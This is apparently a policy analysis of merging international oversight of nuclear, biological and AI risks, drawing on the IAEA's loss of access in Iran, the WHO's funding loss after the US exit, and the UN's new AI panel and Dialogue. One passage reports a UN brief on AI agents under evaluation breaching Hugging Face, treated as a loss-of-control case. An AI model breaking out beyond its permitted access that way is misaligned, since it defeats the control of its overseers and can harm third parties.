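On 12 June 2025 the board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to declare Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran told the agency the same day about a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined. Iranian officials accused the board of giving the attackers a pretext, and Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but not to the bombed ones.

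After the United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, even that access mostly ended. Grossi told the General Conference on 14 September that the agency had been forced to withdraw its inspectors. It had made no field checks for more than six months except one in June at the Bushehr power plant, according to Anadolu Agency's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*. Inspectors were back at Bushehr that same week. In November, Murphy's (2026) *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* reported that the agency had inspected nowhere else in Iran during the quarter.

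Iran's last verified stock included 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which Grossi has said could be enough for up to ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by November 2026 inspectors had not seen it for 17 months. They also did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

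The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges Iran to admit inspectors whatever its relations with Washington, but in practice its cooperation depends on those relations. In RIA Novosti's *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026), Grossi said that access had become linked to, and even dependent on, talks between the United States and Iran, which also covered shipping through the Strait of Hormuz and ceasefire terms. He hoped to return within weeks. According to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (2026), Iran told the agency four months later that even discussions about monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack. Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learned confidential.

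A merger did not cause Iran's conflict with the agency, but it could have spread the conflict to other areas of oversight. If the same organisation had also overseen laboratories and data centres, Iran would have had good reason to shut out the organisation's biologists and computer specialists along with its nuclear inspectors. A government that suspects an organisation of leaking the location of its centrifuges will not trust another department of that organisation with the layout of a vaccine plant.

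The board is probably the greater danger for AI oversight. Russia and China cast two of the three votes against the June 2025 resolution, while the United States voted for it. AI oversight depends above all on cooperation between the United States and China. On a merged board, their diplomats would need to agree on rules for data centres at the same meetings where they were arguing over Iran. Neither country could block a nuclear decision made by vote, but the losing side could retaliate by withholding cooperation on AI.

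A 17-month gap in inspections would also do more damage in AI than it has in Iran. Grossi could say in July that the uranium was probably still where inspectors had last seen it, because satellite images showed no major movements. Satellite images cannot show someone copying an AI model, and the Remote Labor Index scores showed that AI agents can improve greatly in less time. Inspectors who returned after such a gap would know very little about what had changed.

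### What safeguards experience could offer, and what a department could contain

Many people doubt that nuclear inspection is a useful model for governing AI. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that bombs require special materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses. They suggest drawing on the UN's climate panel or the International Telecommunication Union, which regularly revises its radio rules. But they also call the IAEA's safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq in the 1980s, and acknowledge that training AI can require supercomputers.

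The agency's nuclear experience might help with overseeing supercomputers. Inspectors can count and seal advanced chips and check them against sales records, much as they do with fuel rods. The agency also knows how to negotiate access with suspicious governments, protect commercial secrets, and report honestly on what inspectors have not been able to see. An AI agency could get most of this expertise by hiring or borrowing inspectors. The nuclear agency could do little to judge whether a model is dangerous, or to find one that somebody has copied to another country.

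The other reply is that a merged body could put AI in a separate department, so that a dispute over uranium would affect only the nuclear department. The IAEA's record gives this some support, because its conflict with Iran did not stop all its other work. While Iran was refusing access to its bombed sites, inspectors still went to Iran's Bushehr plant, and the agency stayed at Zaporizhzhia and settled its long-standing questions about Syria's past nuclear activities. Bushehr may be a special case, however, because Russia supplies its fuel and Iran has little to hide there.

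A department would be better protected if it had its own treaty, assessed budget and confidentiality rules, so that a state could not suspend one set of obligations by citing a dispute over another. These protections would not help during a bombing campaign, when all inspectors have to leave. Iran also belongs to the chemical weapons organisation, which could be a useful comparison. If that organisation's inspectors kept their access to Iranian factories in 2026 while the IAEA lost most of its access, that would be good evidence for keeping the organisations separate.

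The departments would still share a director. At the conference in September 2026, Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, demanded that the agency say who was attacking the Zaporizhzhia plant, which Russia controls. The IAEA has avoided assigning blame in public, and it needs Russian cooperation to keep its staff at the plant. The director of a merged body would have to protect that access while deciding how firmly to press Moscow about an AI laboratory.

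## The World Health Organization: what happens when a main funder leaves

The United States, which has paid the IAEA late but remained a member, has left the WHO. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, citing the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and its failure to reform. His government declared the exit complete on 22 January 2026. The United States had been the WHO's largest funder, so the aftermath is a fair guide to what could happen to a merged body if its main funder left.

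### Money and jobs

The United States gave the WHO $1.284 billion over 2022 and 2023, according to the WHO's *United States of America* (2024). KFF, an American health policy research group, puts this at 15.6% of the organisation's revenue in *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2025).

The annual loss is harder to estimate, but it was somewhere between $375 million and $680 million. The *Fact Sheet* that the US health department (HHS) issued on the day of the exit gives recent averages of about $111 million in dues and $570 million in voluntary money, which probably include unusually large gifts during the pandemic. Health Policy Watch's *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO* reports that the WHO had expected only $750.9 million from the US for 2024 and 2025 together.

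In May 2025 members approved a base budget of $4.2 billion for the WHO's ordinary programmes in 2026 and 2027. KFF finds that the full approved budget, which also covers emergencies and polio, fell by 9%, from $6.8 billion to $6.2 billion. News reports often give the cut as 21%, but that figure compares the base budget with the $5.3 billion first proposed.

The cut in staff was deeper. Provisional figures in The Independent (Uganda) (2025) showed the workforce shrinking by a quarter, from 9,401 in January 2025 to about 7,000 by June 2026. Of the 2,371 departures, 1,282 were dismissals, and the rest were retirements or voluntary exits. The WHO also cut its headquarters departments from 67 to 36, according to Think Global Health's *World Health Assembly Recap*. Even so, it spent $3.4 billion in 2025 against revenue of $3.1 billion and had to draw on its reserves, according to Center for Global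 Development's *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*.

Other members do not accept that the United States has left. The WHO's constitution has no exit clause, but when the United States joined in 1948 it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid what it owed. It gave notice but refused to pay. Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* put the debt at about $280 million. In May 2026 members agreed to suspend American voting rights a year later if the debt was still unpaid. This is a mild penalty because the United States no longer attends.

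The same article describes a precedent from 1949 and 1950, when seven Soviet-bloc countries tried to leave. The WHO listed them as inactive and let them return a few years later, after they paid a fraction of their arrears. The founders of a merged body could copy this arrangement to make it easy for a state to come back. But the lack of an exit clause in the WHO's treaty did not keep American money or scientists in the organization.

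### Outbreaks and laboratories

The WHO's Contingency Fund for Emergencies allows it to respond to an outbreak before donors have answered an appeal. Think Global Health reports that financial support for the fund fell by more than 30% in 2025. In February 2026, Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus told the executive board that there were "pockets of poverty" in several priority areas, including emergency preparedness (UN News, 2026).

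Three months later, on 17 May, the WHO declared an international emergency over an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. That month, the British representative told the board that the emergencies programme did not have enough resources. By November the number of cases had more than doubled in three months, according to International Health Policies' *IHP news 907* (2026).

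Part of the region affected by Ebola is a war zone, where outbreaks have been hard to contain before. The United States and other Western governments had also cut their direct aid to African health services in 2025, which may have mattered more than any change at the WHO. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the spread of Ebola to the WHO's lost income.

The WHO handled a smaller emergency that spring without obvious trouble. Hantavirus, which rodents carry, broke out on the MV *Hondius*, a cruise ship with passengers and crew from many countries. In a speech on 13 May, Tedros said that a South African laboratory had identified the virus, Britain had alerted other countries through the WHO's reporting system, Cabo Verde had helped evacuate three patients, and Spain had taken the passengers off (WHO, 2026). A WHO employee boarded the ship in Cabo Verde and stayed until the passengers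 were ashore. Less than two weeks later the outbreak was stable. The system still worked for an outbreak of this size, though most of the equipment and staff belonged to national governments.

The WHO's budget does not show the loss of American laboratories. The WHO relies on collaborating centres, outside institutions that do scientific work for it, and 68 of them were in the United States at the end of 2024. Seventeen of these were at the CDC, including an influenza centre that had served the WHO since 1956 and a group that helps other countries identify viruses such as Lassa and Marburg. HHS says it has recalled all American staff from the WHO and suspended or ended hundreds of joint activities. KFF says American scientists no longer join the teams the WHO sends to investigate outbreaks.

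The United States had been paying the whole cost of the WHO's network of more than 700 measles and rubella laboratories. This was roughly $8 million a year, about 1% of what the United States used to give the WHO. In March 2025 the WHO warned that the network might have to shut down without that money. A year later, Global Issues' *WHO says billions saw health gains in 2025 despite funding cuts* (2026) still listed measles surveillance among the gaps. If a single donor paid for one of a merged body's functions, the body could lose that function in the same way, over an amount too small for its board to notice.

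American expertise would be even harder to replace in AI, since most of the leading companies are American. If the United States left an oversight body, the body would lose access to those companies' models and to many of the people who know how to test them.

### What others paid for

Members increased their dues by 20%, which adds about $90 million a year, according to Pharmaceutical Technology. That replaces between an eighth and a quarter of the lost American funding, depending on which estimate is right.

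China promised another $500 million over five years. 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026), on a Taiwanese news site, reported 17 months later that no record of any payment had been found. The report is second-hand, and Taiwan, which Beijing keeps out of the WHO, has its own disputes with both. Even if China pays in full, $100 million a year would not close the funding gap.

By contrast, Germany, another of the largest donors, halved its contribution. People's Health Movement (2026) describes Tedros wearing a German flag pin while he appealed to the government to restore the money.

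By May 2026 Tedros was projecting that the WHO would raise 90% of its base budget, though Health Policy Watch's *Tedros* noted that some of this was promised but not yet paid. The recovery is real, but it partly results from lowering the target by $1.1 billion. The money also comes with more conditions than before. The Center for Global Development calculates that donors have tied 91% of voluntary contributions to specified purposes, so the WHO can't freely move money from a well-funded programme to emergency preparedness.

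Other health organisations could not take over much of the WHO's work, because they depend on many of the same governments. Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries, raised about $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for its next five years. The Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, had raised about $11.3 billion of an $18 billion target by the end of its pledging summit in 2025. The WHO did transfer some surveillance operations to Germany, and it left parts of its humanitarian work to the UN agencies for children and for reproductive health. The United States has been exploring direct agreements with other countries to get information about outbreaks, and considering its own detection system.

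### Three bodies that depend on one treasury

If every institution has the same 10% chance of breaking down in a decade, three separate bodies and a merged one both lose 0.3 functions on average, so merging changes only how likely the losses are to happen together. The WHO's experience suggests that the failures of separate bodies would not be independent. If a shared funder has a 10% chance of leaving during the decade, and each body then has a 50% chance of failing, each body's chance of failing while the funder stays must be about 5.6% to keep its total risk at 10%, because 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.056 ≈ 0.1. The chance of losing all three is then 0.1 × 0.5³ + 0.9 × 0.056³, or about 1.3%.

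| Arrangement | None lost | One lost | Two lost | All three lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate and independent | 72.9% | 24.3% | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Separate, with a shared funder | 77.1% | 17.1% | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Merged | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The shared funder makes losing all three bodies about 13 times as likely as if they were independent, but still only about an eighth as likely as if they were merged. This result depends heavily on how badly the bodies need the funder. If each had a 90% chance of failing after the funder left, the chance of losing all three would be 7.3%, and keeping them separate would give little protection.

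Whether bunching is bad depends on how harm grows with the number of functions lost. If a gap in any one area is enough to cause a catastrophe, the merged body is safer, because it leaves no gap 90% of the time, compared with about 73 to 77% for separate bodies. Separate bodies do better if losing several functions at once is disproportionately harmful. If two losses are four times as bad as one, and three are nine times as bad, the expected harm is 0.36 for independent bodies, 0.47 for bodies with a shared funder and 0.9 for a merged one. Disproportionate harm seems the more realistic assumption, because an institution that survives can lend staff and take over programmes, as the agencies around the dissolved American weapons office did.

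A merger might also change the 10% risk itself, though nobody knows whether it would raise or lower it. The United States left the WHO over a pandemic. If a quarrel over any one of the three hazards could bring down a merged body, and each hazard carried an independent 10% risk of such a quarrel, the body's risk would be 27.1%, and the average loss would rise from 0.3 functions to 0.8. But governments may be slower to leave an organisation that does several things they need. The United States wants nuclear inspections in Iran, and it might have stayed in the WHO and argued if leaving had also meant giving up its seat on the IAEA's board.

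In 2025 and 2026, keeping the organisations separate seems to have contained political disputes better than financial ones. The United States gave UN organisations $3.2 billion in dues and $11 billion in voluntary contributions in 2024, according to Schaefer's (2026) testimony to Congress, so its decisions could hurt dozens of bodies at once. The WHO was dismissing staff while the IAEA was running short of cash. But the United States stayed in the IAEA despite its quarrel with the WHO. Iran paid enough of its WHO arrears in May 2026 to keep its vote there, in a year when it was shutting IAEA inspectors out of almost all its nuclear sites.

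The WHO lost its largest funder and a quarter of its staff but still ran an emergency response, held its annual assembly and negotiated a treaty, so it did not fail in the sense that the calculation assumes. A merged body that lost the same share of its income would probably shrink too, and its members would have to decide which hazard's programs to cut. The Center for Global Development found that the WHO made its largest cuts at headquarters, where much of the global work on disease threats takes place, and smaller ones in the regional and country offices. Poorer members had urged the WHO to protect its work in their countries. They might do the same in a merged body, and more of the cuts would then fall on AI and laboratory inspections.

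A large funder can also change an organisation without leaving it. In 2002, fear that the United States might stop paying helped persuade members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to dismiss its director-general.

### Why the WHO stays out of weapons investigations

The WHO responds to an outbreak in the same way whether it came from a market, a laboratory or a weapon. Its members confirmed this in a 2002 resolution on the public health response to natural, accidental and deliberate releases, passed after the anthrax letters in the United States. Its health regulations require governments to report unusual events "irrespective of origin or source". But the WHO does not judge whether a state has broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

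The UN handles that question. Since the late 1980s, the Secretary-General has had the authority to investigate alleged uses of chemical or biological weapons, using a list of experts and laboratories supplied by governments. Under an agreement signed with the UN in January 2011, the WHO can lend specialists and equipment and advise on epidemiology and laboratory work if the Secretary-General asks. The UN remains in charge of the investigation, and the WHO continues its own health response separately.

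The two organisations used this arrangement in Syria in 2013. The Secretary-General sent a team led by the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, with inspectors from the chemical weapons organisation and medical experts from the WHO. The team established that somebody had used the nerve agent sarin on a large scale near Damascus that August, but it had no mandate to say who. Three institutions combined their skills for one investigation without merging, much as UNSCOM and the IAEA had sent joint teams to Iraqi factories.

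The WHO has a practical reason to keep its distance from weapons inspection. It depends on governments to report outbreaks promptly, and a health ministry will hesitate to report an odd cluster of anthrax cases if doing so might bring weapons inspectors. The WHO also needs access to places where foreign officials are unwelcome. In 2011 the CIA used a sham hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan to look for Osama bin Laden. Militant commanders then banned polio vaccination in parts of the north-west, and gunmen killed dozens of vaccinators and their guards over the following years. Some of that hostility predated the CIA's operation, which then gave it a factual basis.

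The separation has exceptions. WHO teams have regularly inspected safety and security at the two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, that hold the last known stocks of smallpox virus. Both governments agreed to the inspections. The WHO also talks about security when it needs support. Tedros has named health security as one of the organisation's core strengths. At a conference in Berlin in October 2026, health officials and drug company executives urged governments to treat pandemic preparedness as "biodefence" and pay for it as part of national security (Sassmannshausen, *Treat Pandemic Preparedness As Strategic 'Biodefence', Industry And Health Leaders Urge*, 2026). The head of the WHO's emergencies programme was on the panel.

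The WHO would therefore probably accept money and laboratories from a security body, but refuse to let that body control its outbreak reports. It would have good reason to resist letting weapons inspectors use confidential health information, or replacing its board, whose members must be qualified in health, with one made up of defence and foreign ministry officials. Most of the WHO's work, such as that on diabetes and maternal health, has nothing to do with catastrophic risk and would have no obvious place in a merged body designed around nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and AI. Moving only the emergencies programme would solve that problem, but it would separate the people who respond to epidemics from the country offices that first hear about them.

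### A reform that may not propose mergers

Merging health organisations with each other would be much easier than merging them with nuclear inspectors, but governments passed up an opportunity to consider it in 2026. That year the World Health Assembly began a review of the whole system of global health bodies, many of which overlap and compete for the same donors. The terms of the review forbid it to propose "revisions to organizational mandates" or any "specific mergers or consolidations", according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Advances Global Health Architecture Reform*.

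The Center for Global Development noted that the ban was a late addition, which had not been in the version discussed in February or in the consultations on 20 April, and presumed that some of the interested parties had lobbied for it. If so, this is a clear case of turf resistance, because the organisations prevented the question from being asked. The review's task force, which works by consensus, has 25 seats. Fourteen are for governments, and five are for large organisations outside the UN, including Gavi and the Global Fund, which a serious merger plan might well abolish.

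There is also an innocent explanation. Under the text, only an organisation's own governing body can decide on a merger, which is legally correct, and the Assembly has no authority over Gavi. Some of the resistance came from countries that use the services, such as Pakistan, whose delegate warned that "lean must not become synonymous with less". The Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, argued that the review should be allowed to recommend mergers, and Belgium said it did not want a merely cosmetic reform. The WHO gave up some tasks to other agencies in the same period, though it might not have done so if it had not been short of money.

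### Quick regulations and a slow annex

The WHO has one of the fastest ways of making international law. Under its constitution, the Assembly can adopt health regulations by majority vote, and these bind every member that does not reject them within a fixed period. The International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, work this way. In 2022 members shortened the period for rejecting amendments from 18 months to 10.

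Members approved a large set of amendments to these regulations in mid-2024, after about a year and a half of formal talks. The amendments created a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency". They took effect in September 2025, and most countries did not have to ratify them. The regulations also let the Director-General declare an international emergency after taking expert advice, without a vote of the members, which allowed Tedros to act on Ebola the day before the 2026 Assembly opened.

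The United States used its right to opt out and rejected the amendments in July 2025, but this did not delay them for other countries.

Talks on a second instrument, the Pandemic Agreement, have taken much longer. Members decided in December 2021 to negotiate it and adopted it in May 2025, after a committee vote of 124 in favour, none against and 11 abstentions. They left the hardest subject, pathogen access and benefit-sharing, for an annex. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens in return for fair access to the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. The agreement already says that participating manufacturers should make 20% of their production available to the WHO during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation.

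Governments disagree about how binding the exchange should be. Many developing countries want enforceable contracts before they hand over samples. They remember 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu viruses because foreign companies were using them to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. Several countries with large drug industries worry that strict terms would discourage companies from taking part. Members missed their first deadline in May 2026 and extended the talks by a year. After another round in November, WHO reported that members still intended to finish by the Assembly of May 2027. Countries cannot ratify the agreement until the annex is ready, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. By May 2027, more than five years will have passed since members decided to negotiate the agreement, whereas scientists produced the first COVID-19 vaccines in less than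 a year.

The regulations mostly concern what governments do at home, and silence counts as consent. The annex is a bargain between countries where new pathogens are likely to appear and countries where companies make the vaccines, and it is worth little unless enough of both join. This difference probably explains why the regulations moved faster. The WHO's size and breadth don't explain it, because the same members dealt with both instruments in the same building. The consensus rule is at most part of the explanation. Negotiators tried to reach consensus, but the Assembly can adopt an agreement by a two-thirds vote, and it faced almost no open opposition in 2025.

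## The United Nations' choice of separate AI bodies, and what separation costs

Governments at the United Nations founded two new bodies for AI and left the WHO, the IAEA and the Biological Weapons Convention as they were. The General Assembly made the decision in September 2024 as part of the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital policy. One body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members assess the evidence. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss what to do.

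The panel and the Dialogue both have modest mandates under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The panel summarises existing research in one report a year, adds shorter briefs when it sees a need, and may not prescribe policy. Its members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Dialogue lasts up to two days and covers topics including safety, human rights and open-source software. Its two co-chairs write a summary, so governments do not have to negotiate a text.

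Neither body received a budget of its own. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions. The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as donors. Voluntary funding invites suspicion. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed the companies it was assessing. Such ties do not show that anyone altered a finding, but a body funded by assessed contributions would be less open to that suspicion.

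### From decision to first report

| Date | Step | Months since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | The Assembly decides to create the panel and the Dialogue | 0 |
| August 2025 | It agrees on their terms of reference | 11 |
| February 2026 | It appoints the panel's members | 17 |
| March 2026 | The panel first meets | 17 to 18 |
| July 2026 | Preliminary report and first Dialogue | 21 |
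| September 2026 | First thematic brief | 24 |

The scientists needed less than four of the 21 months between the decision and the report. Governments and UN officials spent the rest agreeing on terms and choosing members. According to the panel, the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, it would have grown between 8-fold and 38-fold over those 21 months.

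The UN General Assembly had adopted the terms without a vote, but by February 2026 the United States objected to the panel. Its delegate called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly appointed the members anyway, by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States. Under a consensus rule, the American objection would have stopped the appointments. Two Americans still sit on the panel, and a White House adviser spoke at the first Dialogue. But being outvoted over a panel that only writes reports does a government little harm, so the episode is a poor guide to how the United States would react to an inspectorate.

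The report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, child safety and security. The United Nations (2026) describes it as initial work ahead of a comprehensive report in 2027. The first brief focused on one incident, a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Experts at a Brookings forum were already discussing the breach on 23 July, so the brief took at least two months, which is very fast for the UN but slow for an emergency.

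More than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries attended the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) lists the initiatives Guterres announced there, including a child safety pledge, a network for building countries' capacity and a Global Fund for AI. No government took on a binding obligation. The Global Network Initiative describes a side event where participants complained that AI diplomacy had created places to exchange views without making clear how anyone's contribution affected the outcome.

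*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Developing countries have defended technical cooperation at the IAEA for decades, and they would probably make similar demands of any AI body with money to spend. Safety would therefore have to compete with capacity-building for funds even in an institution that dealt only with AI.

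### The calls for a global framework

At an AI safety summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres called on governments to develop a "multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, with independent and credible oversight. He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses so countries could learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

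His framework would cover only AI. The next day he told the Security Council to build on the panel and the Dialogue. He mentioned nuclear energy, alongside aviation and medicine, but as an example of a technology that people trust because its makers are held accountable for it (Xinhua carried the speech).

Ivonne A-Baki, one of the eight candidates to succeed him, had gone further in September. A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated, said in an interview published in Lithuanian (Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, 2026) that governments should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. She did not propose a shared institution for the two hazards. Rafael Grossi, another candidate, was more doubtful about governing AI at all.

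A year is very little time to do what Guterres asked. The Assembly needed eleven months to settle the terms of two bodies that have no powers. The second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will last two days at most and is the last one mandated. Its co-chairs must consult governments to reach "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation. During the session that opens in September 2027, the Assembly may decide whether to continue the Dialogue and the panel.

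Some people who find the present arrangements inadequate also want an institution only for AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency that would support common standards for testing and reporting incidents. Both served on the advisory body whose work led to the panel. They would let a coalition of willing states begin, because "waiting for unanimity would mean paralysis". One of the main problems they list is fragmentation among the AI rules that the European Union, the United States, China and others are writing. Combining AI with nuclear and biological oversight would not fix this. China is also setting up its own World AI Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries, none of them Western, joined in July 2026.

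### Two assessments of AI instead of one

The British government commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, before the UN panel existed. In August 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues), which advised on how the two efforts should fit together. It argued that no single organisation could do everything that governments wanted from such an assessment. Broad participation makes governments more likely to accept the findings, but it slows the work. Covering more subjects interests more countries and also gives them more to disagree about.

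The paper recommended two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments closely involved, as they are in the UN's climate panel. A separate body of scientists would produce a narrower one on advanced AI every year. The UN could in theory run both, but the paper warned that this would put the second report's "speed, focus, and independence" at risk.

Governments followed half of this advice. The narrower report continued outside the UN, and its latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), was published in February with contributions from over 100 experts. But the Assembly also appointed independent scientists to its own panel and asked them for annual reports, which governments do not approve line by line.

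The UN panel worked faster than the Carnegie paper would suggest. It wrote its report in about the time the climate panel might spend planning one. Bengio's group still got started more quickly, presenting an interim report in May 2024, about six months after governments commissioned it. Part of the UN panel's speed depended on having this second organisation, whose finished work it cited repeatedly.

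The warning about focus is better supported. The UN report covers crop forecasts, AI companions and translation errors in Tigrinya, but gives the misuse of biology a single entry in a list of evidence gaps. That breadth was deliberate, because most member states care more about access to AI than about its most extreme risks. But the panel then chose loss of control for its first brief, so a broad mandate did not prevent it from concentrating on a narrow danger when an incident made it urgent.

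Carnegie's argument against having one organisation run both reports is untested, because nobody has tried that arrangement. Experience so far shows only that two assessments can coexist and be useful to each other. It probably helps that Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other.

### An engineered virus between mandates

Separating the bodies has drawbacks, most clearly in biology. The General Assembly limited the UN's AI panel to the "non-military domain", so the panel treats the misuse of chemistry and biology as outside its mandate wherever military matters are involved. If a terrorist group and a government laboratory used the same AI model to design the same virus, the panel could fully study only the terrorist group's use.

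The Biological Weapons Convention covers the government laboratory, but its members have not yet agreed to create their scientific committee. The WHO would respond to an outbreak without judging whether it was an attack. Even in the case the panel can study, it reports that the actual danger is "poorly understood", although AI is lowering the expertise needed to make and use engineered biological agents. The same limit prevents the panel from studying the use of AI in nuclear command systems, which Guterres called a recipe for catastrophe. The IAEA's safeguards do not cover those systems either.

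A merger probably would not close these gaps. Governments deliberately excluded military uses of AI, and those that wanted the exclusion would want it in a merged body's treaty too. The Assembly could also remove it from the panel's terms without a merger. The *International AI Safety Report* already does some of the work, since it is not bound by the UN's restriction and also discusses biosecurity.

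A merged secretariat might still have noticed more. The nine UN officials who served as rapporteurs for the panel's report came from the bodies for telecommunications, education and culture, human rights, industrial development and peacekeeping. None came from the WHO, the IAEA or the disarmament office that houses the biological convention's staff. A single institution would probably have had a biologist on hand, without anyone having to think of inviting one from another body.

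### Few experts and too many meetings

Every new body needs people who understand frontier AI, few of whom work outside AI companies. The panel says that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. Its members held a three-day meeting and more than 60 online meetings in about three months, and they serve in a personal capacity alongside their careers. If the biological convention's members finally create their scientific committee, both it and the WHO will want some of the same people.

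The bodies have coped so far by sharing people, as Bengio's two posts show. Sharing him saves effort and keeps the two reports consistent, but two assessments under one leader are less independent than they look, and a mistake in his judgement could appear in both. A merged body would need fewer committees, which would save scarce time, but it would not train more specialists.

Small countries have a different problem, because they may have too few diplomats to attend every meeting. From late June to 20 July 2026, they could have sent people to a US summit on AI supply chains, three UN events in Geneva and China's AI conference in Shanghai. The Geneva events overlapped, so on 7 July a government with one technology diplomat in the city had to choose among the Dialogue, the AI for Good summit of the UN's telecommunications agency and a forum on the information society. The biological convention's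 working group met in Geneva the following month.

The Assembly foresaw part of this problem. It placed the first Dialogue next to the AI for Good summit so that delegates could attend both in one trip, and it encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries. The high attendance suggests that this helped. A merged body could go further by coordinating the dates of meetings on all three hazards, but it would have no control over what is scheduled in Washington or Shanghai.

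### What the UN80 mergers promise

Guterres launched the UN80 reform in March 2025, when the UN was short of cash, and the organisation has since considered mergers of its own to save money. A memorandum leaked that spring raised the idea of combining dozens of agencies into four departments. In September, Guterres made narrower proposals. He proposed studying whether to merge UN Women with UNFPA, the UN's reproductive health agency, and whether to merge the UN's development programme with the office that manages its projects. He also suggested closing UNAIDS, the joint programme on AIDS, by the end of 2026.

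The promised savings come from having one head office, one board and one set of administrative staff instead of two. They are separate from the larger cuts that Guterres made at the same time. He asked for a 2026 regular budget about 15% below the previous year's, with almost a fifth fewer posts, mainly by abolishing and moving jobs in the UN's own Secretariat. The agencies he wanted to merge are funded mostly by voluntary contributions, so any savings there would appear in other accounts.

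Much of the opposition came from people the agencies serve. Women's organisations feared that combining UN Women and UNFPA would weaken both at a time when several governments were attacking reproductive rights. AIDS campaigners objected to the early closing date for UNAIDS, which already had its own plan to shrink. The fear that a merged body will neglect one of its subjects is reasonable, even though agency staff had jobs to protect and may have encouraged some of the opposition. Former health staff at the US weapons office had much the same complaint.

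None of these mergers would combine AI with nuclear or biological oversight, which would be harder to do. UN Women and UNFPA both answer to the General Assembly, which created UN Women in 2010 by merging four smaller offices. It could merge its AI panel and Dialogue as easily, but not the IAEA, the WHO or the biological convention, because each of those has its own treaty and members. Combining them would also save very little, since the biological convention's budget is about 0.3% of the IAEA's regular budget and the AI panel already borrows most of its staff.

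### Ways to work together without merging

Arrangements looser than a merger could reduce the drawbacks of separation. Pouget and colleagues list memoranda of understanding, observer status, joint events and shared advisers or staff, but caution that too many ties could slow the faster partner. The table compares four designs by how far each avoids the risks of a merger.

| Design | Agenda crowding | Single point of failure | Delay from the consensus rule | Turf resistance |
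|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liaison agreement, with a duty to pass on warnings | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it once the agreement is in force | Mostly avoids it |
| Joint team for one investigation | Mostly avoids it | Partly, since teams may share transport and offices | Avoids it if directors can send staff without a vote | Partly, since the bodies may quarrel over who reports |
| Shared pool of technical staff | Only if each hazard has reserved hours | Partly, since losing the pool would weaken every body | Mostly avoids it | Partly, since bodies may keep their best people |
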